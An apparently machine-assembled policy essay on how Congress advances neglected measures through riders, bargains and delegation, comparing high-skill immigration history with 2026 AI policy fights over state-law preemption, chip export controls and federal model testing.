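Suppose, using invented numbers, that a measure has a 10% chance of passing alone. The annual defense bill is almost certain to pass, so adding the measure to it would raise that chance to about 15%, even if negotiators would drop the measure 85% of the time. A grand bargain with a 20% chance of passing would improve the measure's chances only if the measure would stay in the deal more than half the time. This calculation leaves out what a sponsor gives up in a trade.

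### The three times Congress expanded the H-1B

Congress has expanded the H-1B program three times, once through a standalone bill and twice through riders.

| Law | Increase | Route and votes | What critics received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Cap raised from 65,000 to 115,000 for two years, then 107,500 for one | Rider on a year-end spending law; earlier versions had passed the Senate 78–20 and the House 288–133 | A $500 fee for training and scholarships; extra rules for companies that depend heavily on H-1B workers |
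| 2000 | Cap raised to 195,000 for three years; universities and research institutions exempted | Standalone bill; Senate 96–1, House by voice vote | A separate law that doubled the fee to $1,000 |
| 2004 | 20,000 extra visas a year for people with advanced US degrees | Rider on a spending law that passed the House 344–51 and the Senate 65–30 | A fee of up to $1,500, a $500 antifraud fee and tighter wage rules |

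Employers first used up the 65,000 visas in 1997, during the technology boom. Senator Spencer Abraham, a Michigan Republican, got an increase through the Senate in May 1998. The Clinton administration threatened a veto unless the bill did more for American workers, so the sponsors added the training fee and the extra rules. Senator Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, then blocked a quick vote on the compromise, and negotiators put it in the spending law.

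The extra rules were weaker than they sounded. Companies that depended on H-1B workers had to state that they had tried to recruit Americans and had not displaced any. But the rules did not cover H-1B workers who had a master's degree or earned at least $60,000. Congress did not tie that figure to inflation, so over time the exemption covered more and more ordinary jobs. Critics who remember this have good reason to distrust the next compromise.

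In 2000 Senate Democrats tried to amend an H-1B visa bill to let several hundred thousand immigrants, most without legal status, apply for green cards. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, used the Senate's rules to keep the amendment off the floor. Democrats then had to vote on the visas alone, five weeks before an election in which both parties wanted the technology industry's support. Only one senator voted no. The House passed the bill that evening, when few members were present. Congress enacted a reduced version of the legalization plan separately in December.

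The bill had less support among senators than the 96–1 vote suggests. Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, said afterward that many of his colleagues opposed it but would not admit this while they were asking technology companies for donations. Employers could evidently reward politicians enough to win their votes when they all wanted the same simple change.

The increase did not last. After the technology crash, employers filled fewer than 80,000 of the 195,000 places in each of 2002 and 2003, so not many of them fought to keep the higher cap. The cap fell back to 65,000 in October 2003. A year later the economy had recovered, and employers used up a full year's visas on the first day. In 2004 Congress permanently added 20,000 visas a year, which replaced only a small part of what employers had lost.

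None of the three laws raised the yearly limit on green cards. The 2000 law did let the government issue about 130,000 that had gone unused in earlier years, and it let workers stay past six years while they waited for a green card. These changes helped the people who were waiting, but they also made it easier for Congress to do nothing more about the backlog.

### The green card exemption of 2022

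In February 2022 the House passed the America COMPETES Act, a large bill on competition with China, by 222 to 210. One section exempted people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics from the green card limits, along with people with master's degrees in those subjects who worked in critical industries. Only one Republican voted for the bill.

The Senate had passed its own competition bill in 2021, by 68 to 32, without an exemption, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to add one. Any agreement needed at least ten Republican votes in the Senate. By most accounts the main obstacle was Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, who did not want to change immigration law through a bill about something else. Republican senators usually defer to their party's senior member on a committee when a bill involves that committee's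 subject.

At the end of June the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, threatened to end the talks if Democrats kept working on a separate, party-line budget bill. Democrats responded by keeping only the parts with the most support. The CHIPS and Science Act, with about $52 billion for making computer chips in the United States, passed the Senate 64–33 and the House 243–187 in July. It left out many provisions, including the exemption.

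Grassley's opposition put the exemption in trouble, but its supporters also gave way. House Democrats wanted the exemption less than they wanted the factories. The companies that might have insisted on it were also waiting for the $52 billion, and no sensible chip maker would risk a factory subsidy to help its engineers get green cards.

The exemption also offered its critics no concessions, whereas the H-1B increases had come with fees and worker protections, however weak. In 2022 the larger bill was supposed to be attractive enough to win votes for the exemption without concessions, but Republicans could have the larger bill without the exemption. Supporters tried to attach a narrower exemption to that summer's defense bill, but their amendment never got a House vote.

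### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The defense authorization bill did carry another neglected policy that year, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, had introduced the act in June. The defense bill passed the House 350–80 and the Senate 83–11, and became law in December.

The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess threats that could kill a large part of humanity or end civilization over the next 30 years. These threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies. The agencies must repeat the assessment every ten years and must also plan how to keep civilians supplied and safe after a catastrophe.

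This was close to an ideal rider because it cost almost nothing, imposed no duties on companies and gave neither party a reason to object. Portman and Peters were the two senior members of the Senate homeland security committee, so they had some influence over the final text. Even so, the final text left out the permanent interagency committee proposed in the original bill.

A law that nobody opposes may also do little. The RAND Corporation published the first assessment, which covered AI, in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. But the act does not require anyone to reduce the risks an assessment identifies. It probably helps AI safety mainly by giving officials a reason to study the subject, which some administrations will use and others will ignore.

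### The AI bargain of June 2026

The technology industry had first tried to get preemption of state AI laws without giving anything in return. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those laws into their main budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That autumn supporters tried to add preemption to the defense bill, but negotiators left it out. Attaching preemption to must-pass bills did not work because it had many determined opponents, including Republican governors, who noticed each attempt.

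Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The draft offered a trade. Roll Call describes most of the terms below, and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the audits would take place twice a year.

| What AI companies would get | What safety advocates would get |
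|---|---|
| No state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years | Public safety frameworks from developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| One set of federal rules in place of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Regular outside audits, and fines of up to $1 million a day |
| An end to a California law that makes developers summarize their training data | $300 million for CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models |

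States could still regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. The draft also included unrelated provisions meant to win support, such as one renewing until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Political objections had held up that renewal.

#### The case for the deal

Anton Leicht had recommended a similar bargain in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, building on a proposal from Dean Ball, another AI policy writer. Leicht argued that safety advocates and people who want faster AI development, the two groups that had dominated AI policy, were both about to lose influence to people worried about jobs and children. He thought each group therefore had more to gain from a quick agreement with the other than from winning their old argument.

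He also argued that copying California's disclosure law into federal law would not be enough, because safety advocates already had that law and would damage their alliances by accepting preemption. They would need something like light-touch testing before release. In exchange, they would have to keep popular but unrelated causes out of the bill, since each addition would make it less attractive to the industry. The bill would preempt state laws on more subjects than its safety rules covered, but those rules would be strong.

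Leicht thought the bargaining should start in private, because a safety group that negotiated openly with the industry would anger its allies even if the talks failed, and whichever side asked first could look desperate. He wanted a deal before the midterms because he expected the next Congress to be more partisan about AI. He acknowledged that Congress might fail to pass a law even if both sides agreed.

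The June draft met many of his conditions, but it was broad, covering the workforce as well as safety. It was also published for comment, so groups that had never been part of a private agreement could attack it right away.

#### The case against it

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that the draft would make federal rules a ceiling on state laws instead of a floor. In his view, state legislators had acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, and the draft would stop them just as AI was changing fastest.

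Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, opposed the draft, though he liked its attention to catastrophic risk. He thought that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it overrides, and that several states already did more for children and consumers than the draft would.

Obernolte and Trahan could reply that many of the laws Steinhauser had in mind deal with how companies use AI, which the draft left to the states. But developing a model is hard to separate from using it. For instance, a state might ban chatbots that encourage self-harm, and a developer could comply only by training its model differently. Courts would have to decide whether that law regulated use or development, and companies would have an incentive to sue. The critics' objection is therefore stronger than it seems from a quick reading of the exemptions.

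Labor unions and consumer advocates joined the opposition, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. As Leicht had predicted, unions had little reason to support rules about disasters. State legislatures have also been more willing than Congress to act on layoffs and workplace surveillance.

Americans for Responsible Innovation began its advertising campaign against Trahan in Massachusetts earlier that week, before the draft was public. The advertisements urged her to oppose "a ban on state AI legislation". The timing made tactical sense because a sponsor can change a draft more easily than a finished bill. But it also meant that many of her constituents first heard her proposal described as a ban, and other members of Congress could see what happened to a Democrat who negotiated over preemption.

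#### What refusing the deal achieved

The critics got part of what they wanted. The FRONTIER Act overrode fewer state laws than the June draft, though its sponsors still described it as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also left out the draft's CAISI money and whistleblower protections. November's SAFE AI outline was closer still to the critics' position.

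Judged only by the proposed texts, refusing the first offer has worked well for defenders of state law, and Leicht's warning that the terms would get worse looks mistaken so far. But none of these texts is law, and each month of bargaining is another month without federal rules. Leicht pointed out that even the wait until January 2027 was long compared with the time between new AI models.

The three-year limit also made the June offer better for safety advocates than the word "preemption" suggests. If the three years had started when the president signed the bill, a law enacted in late 2026 would have let states act again in late 2029. Employers once won a temporary increase to 195,000 H-1B visas a year, and three years later they had to start again. Under the June draft, the AI companies would have been the ones who had to go back to Congress and ask for more. A cautious state legislator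 might still have worried that Congress would extend the ban.

### Chip rules in the defense bill

By early December 2026 the AI measures closest to becoming law were riders on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that members of Congress were trying to add three export measures aimed at China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the current versions:

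- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar rules.

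A similar attempt had failed in 2025. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer their best chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the final defense bill. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

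In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, an accusation Beijing denies. He returned 11 days later. Members of both parties called for tighter rules, and Speaker Mike Johnson said a consensus was developing in Congress, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

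Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, had not publicly taken a side until December 3, when he signaled his support. Faisal writes that the leaders of both chambers had already agreed to include the three measures in the defense bill and that the last approval they needed was Scott's. As of December 4, neither chamber had voted on the bill, and negotiators had not released the final text, though they might do so within days.

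Banks used a defense bill both years, so that alone cannot explain the different outcomes. This time, the scandal made it embarrassing to side with Nvidia, and party leaders backed the measures. Banks had also kept working on the issue after he lost. The sponsors compromised too, by letting companies such as the Dutch firm ASML service restricted machines in China if they got American permission. An earlier version would have banned such servicing completely.

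The defense bill offers some protection from a veto. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump wants more military spending and money for the war in Iran, so he will have to sign the bill with almost anything in it. That is probably right, but Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Steinhauser, who campaigns for AI safety laws, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%. He gave that estimate on the day Scott announced his support, so it may already be out of date.

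Even a must-pass bill can be delayed. In July the House approved its defense bill by only 216 to 212, because most Democrats objected to the war, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House Republicans had also arranged to attach Trump's voter identification bill. A chip rule that most members supported therefore depended for months on disputes about Iran and voting.

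Some people object to riders in principle. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that passing the defense bill without the chip rules would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. A stronger general objection is that members must accept or reject a huge bill as a whole and may barely discuss a rider's effects. An 18-month ban on selling a major product to China deserves more debate than a study of distant catastrophes, which needs little.

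### Is AI safety repeating the history of immigration reform?

As with the 2013 immigration bill, each side of the AI bargain may hold out for the whole package and get none of it. Preemption is the main thing AI companies want from Congress, so safety advocates have the same reason not to let it pass alone that many Democrats had with high-skill visas. The companies have little reason to accept federal testing rules without preemption.

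But the two halves of the AI bargain are more closely related than those of the immigration bargain. A law that sets national rules for frontier developers has to settle what happens to state rules on the same subject, whereas Congress could have issued more green cards to engineers in 2013 without deciding the future of 11 million unauthorized immigrants. The AI bargain is also smaller, and a few committees could handle most of it.

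Safety advocates can also wait more easily than supporters of high-skill immigration could. If talks in Congress fail, California's law remains in force and New York's takes effect in January. States cannot issue green cards, so engineers in the queue get no relief while Congress debates. Safety groups therefore lose less by rejecting a bad deal, but a deal is also harder to reach because they will expect more in return for giving up state laws they already have.

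Linking a measure to a larger bill helps most when both sides' concessions concern the same subject and somebody powerful would rather lose the bill than drop the measure. The H-1B increase of 1998 met the first condition, since people worried about American workers got a training fund and some protections. The 2022 exemption met neither condition. Linking can also let one side block a popular measure until it gets something much harder to pass. In 2000 Lott could prevent this because he controlled the Senate floor and Democrats did not want to vote against the technology industry.

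For AI, this suggests separating the measures that conflict with state law from the rest. CAISI funding, research grants and whistleblower protection take nothing away from the states, so their supporters don't need to wait for an agreement on preemption. They could try attaching them to a spending bill or the defense bill, as Portman and Peters did, if a senior member of the right committee were willing to defend the measures. Mandatory testing will probably need a trade, because the companies that would bear the cost want something in return.

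The most promising trade for high-skill immigration may be between its supporters and H-1B critics. Congress could exempt some advanced graduates from the green card limits and, in the same bill, make it harder for outsourcing firms to underpay temporary workers. Durbin has long wanted more green cards, and both he and Grassley want stricter H-1B rules. Mike Lee won Grassley's support for his country-limits bill in 2019 partly by adding some of those rules. But Lee's bill would have barely changed the number of immigrants, while an exemption would raise it. Grassley might accept that in exchange for rules he has sought since 2007, but other Republicans who want less immigration could still block the bill.

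## Can the decision be handed to someone other than Congress?

Any trade on green cards would still make members vote for the part they find most painful. Congress has sometimes avoided such votes by letting a president, an agency or a commission decide.

### Why legislators give decisions away

Delegating a decision spreads the blame for it. A member of Congress whose district loses a military base can attack the commission that chose to close it, and may still be reelected. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains.

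Delegation can also combine many local losses into one vote. Suppose, using invented numbers, that closing a base saves taxpayers $43.5 million a year, or $100,000 for each of the 435 House districts, but costs the base's own district $20 million. If the House votes on one base at a time, helping a colleague save a base costs each other member's district only $100,000, and the colleague will return the favor, so every base stays open. If the House votes once on a list of 30 bases, 405 districts gain $3 million each and 30 lose.

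Many laws depend on technical details that specialists understand better than legislators do, and an agency can update those details without a new law.

### The 1934 trade act

In 1930 President Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley tariff bill, which raised taxes on imports, even though more than 1,000 economists had signed a petition against it. Congress had written the bill item by item, with members trading votes to protect each other's local industries.

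Four years later Congress gave up most of that work. Cordell Hull, Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of state, had campaigned for lower tariffs since his early years in the House, and he persuaded Roosevelt to back the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act. It worked like this:

1. The president could negotiate with other countries and cut any US tariff by up to half in return for cuts abroad.
2. An agreement took effect without another vote in Congress. A treaty would have needed two-thirds of the Senate.
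3. The president's power to make new agreements expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

The House passed the act 274 to 111 and the Senate 57 to 33, with most Republicans opposed. By 1945 the United States had made agreements with 27 countries. The average tariff on taxed imports fell from about 46% in 1934 to about 12% in the early 1960s, but the act caused only part of the decline. Many tariffs were fixed sums per pound or per yard, so they shrank relative to the value of the goods as prices rose. The economist Douglas Irwin found that this effect caused much of the decline.

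The act lasted because it created its own supporters. Under the old system, a tariff cut hurt producers noticeably and brought consumers a benefit they hardly noticed. Under the new one, each cut came with a foreign concession that helped particular American exporters, who then lobbied Congress to renew the president's power. Renewal was still close at times, passing the Senate by only five votes in 1940.

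Presidents can also use delegated power for the opposite purpose. In 2018 President Trump raised tariffs on steel under a national security clause in a 1962 trade law that Congress had passed mainly to lower tariffs.

### The base closure commission

The Defense Department closed no major base in the decade before 1988. A 1977 law required it to notify Congress and study the environmental effects before closing a large base, which gave local members time to stop the closure. Nearly everyone agreed that the country had too many bases, but no member wanted to lose one.

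Dick Armey, a junior Texas Republican in the House minority, proposed letting a commission choose which military bases to close. His amendment lost by seven votes in 1987, and a version became law in October 1988. The secretary of defense appointed 12 commissioners, who had until the end of the year to produce a list. The secretary had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, Congress could stop the closures only by passing a resolution against the whole list, which the president could veto.

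This reversed the usual advantage of opponents in Congress. A bill normally dies if nobody finds time for it, but here the closures went ahead unless both chambers acted. The commission recommended closing 86 sites completely, including 16 major bases. In April 1989 the House voted 381 to 43 against blocking the list.

In 1990 Congress created a more independent commission, whose members needed Senate confirmation, for three more rounds of base closures. The Defense Department used published criteria to propose a list of bases to close, the commissioners visited bases and held public hearings, and the president could send the list back once. The first four rounds closed 97 major bases and, by the Defense Department's estimate, saved about $7 billion a year.

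Congress then lost trust in the process. In 1995 the commission voted to close large Air Force repair depots in California and Texas, and President Clinton, who faced re-election in 1996, tried to keep the jobs there by handing the work to private contractors. Many members thought he had broken the rule against picking favorites, and Congress did not allow another round until 2005. That round cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $21 billion, and GAO cut the projected 20-year savings from about $36 billion to $10 billion. From 2012 the Defense Department repeatedly asked for another round, at one point estimating that about a fifth of its capacity was surplus, but Congress refused each time.

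A commission like this works best when the parties share a goal and mainly disagree about who should bear the loss. High-skill immigration fits poorly because Congress would first have to decide whether the commission could raise total immigration, which is what the parties disagree about. A commission could more easily adjust the number of green cards within a range Congress had accepted. The Migration Policy Institute, a think tank, proposed a standing commission in 2009 to recommend regular changes to work-based immigration. The Senate's 2013 immigration bill would have created a bureau to adjust the number of visas for a new category of less-skilled workers.

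### How Canada adopted its points system

Canada began selecting immigrants by points on October 1, 1967, through a cabinet regulation. Its 1952 Immigration Act already let the cabinet decide who could enter, so Prime Minister Lester Pearson's government, which lacked a majority in the House of Commons, did not need a new law.

An independent applicant, meaning one without a close relative as a sponsor, generally needed 50 points out of 100.

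| Factor | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Education and training | 20 |
| Personal qualities, judged by an officer | 15 |
| Demand for the occupation | 15 |
| Occupational skill | 10 |
| Age | 10 |
| Job offer | 10 |
| English and French | 10 |
| Relative in Canada | 5 |
| Job prospects in the chosen area | 5 |

The rules replaced a system that had long favored Europeans and left much to the discretion of individual officers. The points system had operated for nearly a decade when Parliament passed a new immigration act in 1976. Later governments changed the points and the pass mark many times but kept the points system.

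Canada's system has probably lasted partly because each government could adjust it instead of abolishing it. That flexibility also lets a government admit fewer people, which Americans who admire it would have to accept. In October 2024, the government cut its 2025 target for new permanent residents from 500,000 to 395,000 without a vote in Parliament.

The US executive branch cannot adopt Canada's system on its own, because Congress has written the visa numbers and most of the selection rules into statute. Congress would have to vote to give up those decisions.

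### US visa rules that changed with the president

Presidents have instead changed the rules that statutes leave open, and their successors have often changed them back.

| Policy | First loosened | What the first Trump administration did | What the Biden administration did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary stays for foreign startup founders | January 2017, regulation | Delayed the rule, then proposed to abolish it | Revived it in May 2021 |
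| Accepting earlier findings when the same worker renews a visa | 2004, guidance | Ended the practice in October 2017 | Restored it in April 2021; made it a regulation in December 2024 |
| Work permits for some H-1B holders' spouses | 2015, regulation | Planned to end them but never finished | Dropped the plan in January 2021 |

The administration ended the guidance with a memo, but it left office without completing either repeal. To repeal a regulation, an administration normally has to publish a proposal, take public comment and defend the repeal in court. In December 2017, a judge ruled that the administration had delayed the startup rule without first publishing a proposal and taking public comment.

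Even so, the uncertainty had some of the same effect as a repeal, because founders deciding where to spend the next five years had little reason to rely on a program the government had promised to abolish.

Officials can also change results without changing a rule, by asking for more evidence or interpreting the rule more strictly. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group that favors more immigration, calculated that the government denied 6% of petitions for new H-1B employment in 2015, 24% in 2018 and 2% in 2022. The denial rate began to fall before Biden took office, after courts rejected some of the stricter policies. The $100,000 H-1B fee was a much larger change, and it was also made quickly.

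An administration that wants its policy to last should therefore prefer a regulation to a memo, and a statute to either.

### CAISI and the June 2026 order

CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, began with even less protection than those visa rules. The Biden administration created its predecessor in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. No statute lets CAISI demand access to a model or stop its release, so it depends on companies agreeing to cooperate.

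Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require the government to tell the public what it found.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump gave the leading role in testing to other agencies. The text of his order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with several steps:

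1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical systems such as hospitals and power companies can improve their defenses first.

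The order requires only consultation with NIST. This makes some sense, since the NSA knows more about hacking than a standards office does. But the test covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon might not qualify.

The first draft allowed 90 days of access. Lawfare, a national security law site, reports that the White House canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, after phone calls from technology leaders including David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. They mostly worried that the order would slow American companies down. Some critics also feared that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The final order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release.

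### How Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, wherever they lived. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing both models from everyone, which it did until July 1.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules let Commerce privately tell a company that it now needs a license to export a particular item. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

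Using a chatbot may not legally count as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover.

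Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained about this. But the rules also exempt finished programs that a foreigner could, with much effort, convert back into source code, so the possibility of copying has not usually been enough to bring a product under the rules. The administration had also weakened its position in 2025 by repealing a Biden rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

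A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Whether or not the order was legal, it had already worked, because a developer can lose weeks of sales before a court rules.

### The argument that this is licensing without a statute

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Adam Conner, who wrote the article for the left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company would be reluctant to refuse a government request.

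Writers on the right saw the same pattern. A contributor to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) predicted at the signing that the voluntary program would become compulsory in practice, and within the month considered this proven. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

The evidence for this is good but limited. The public knows of one order and one request that summer, and the government lifted its restrictions on all three models within three weeks. A real license would also give a company a published standard to meet and a decision it could appeal, both of which it currently lacks. Just Security points out that the order cites no statute that could support compulsory licensing, and expects courts to stop any open attempt to create it. That limits what the government can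 formally require, but informal pressure is harder to challenge.

#### Who can check the decisions

The administration reportedly finished the testing framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but officials then withheld key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

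Secrecy makes favoritism easier. Conner imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other party. He has no evidence that this has happened. But the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, so even a justified order against it was bound to look like retaliation.

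Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. But officials could still publish the rule that determines which models need testing, as Tech Policy Press suggests.

The power to restrict a model has broader support than the anger at its use might suggest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing shows is unacceptably risky, with protections against political favoritism. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thinks Amodei presumably did not have a "standardless export letter" in mind. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with required disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule them.

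#### Whether it would last

Some of the order's tasks resemble ones in Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked. The next president could revoke this one too. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing money and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the new center that is supposed to coordinate software repairs.

The testing could outlast the order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous abilities, and that Biden's order had a weaker foundation. A future Congress could write that benchmark into law instead of starting again.

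CAISI's recent history is less encouraging. In September Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) says it is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The House bill to put CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish, but a statute would also have to protect its independence and its right to publish.

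### Leaving the decision to the companies

On September 29, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-page safety agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories. The agreement calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

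The companies also promised to work on stopping their systems from unintentionally hacking others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but named no members. Such a board would have no more legal power than CAISI unless Congress gave it more.

Self-regulation is quick, and the companies know their models best. But a company that breaks this promise faces no stated penalty, and it has the most reason to break it when a rival is about to release something better. The agreement mentions possible future laws, so it leaves room for Congress to act.

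### Which AI decisions suit delegation

Congress can sensibly delegate a decision when experts are better placed to make it and the answer will change often. It should keep decisions about who pays, how severely to punish and whose interests come first.

| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the rules cover | An agency, within limits set by Congress | Developers may learn to build dangerous models with less computing |
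| How to test for dangerous abilities | An agency | Methods change quickly, and some must stay secret |
| What an incident report must contain | An agency | Officials will learn which details are useful |
| Whether to stop a particular model | An agency, under a power Congress creates | An emergency cannot wait for a vote, but the company needs a right to appeal |
| Who compensates victims | Congress | This is a choice about fairness as much as safety |
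| Maximum fines | Congress | Agencies cannot create their own power to punish |
| Money for testing and research | Congress | The Constitution requires an appropriation |
| Whether to override state laws | Congress | States lose power, and an agency can do this only under federal law |

Even the technical decisions have winners and losers. In the dispute over H-1B wages, the percentiles the Labor Department chooses determine which graduates and employers lose out. A computing threshold similarly determines which AI companies must pay for audits. Delegation also moves the lobbying to the agency, where few voters are watching.

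Congress also has to write clear instructions, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An agency that relied on an old export law to control these models could easily lose in court.

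A version of the base closure procedure could help with thresholds such as the FRONTIER Act's, which officials could raise but not lower. Congress could have an expert body propose raising or lowering them each year, and the changes would take effect unless Congress passed a resolution against them. Members would not have to vote for a stricter rule, and a few opponents could not stop one by delaying it. The procedure would work only if Congress had already agreed that dangerous models need testing, just as members in 1988 agreed that some bases should close.

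Somebody also has to get the delegation through Congress, as Hull and Armey did. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, could sponsor it. In October she released a framework that would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), and she could chair the committee once Democrats take control in January. Getting President Trump to sign the bill may be harder. He has already stopped two models without a new law and might see little reason to accept one that gives companies hearings and deadlines.
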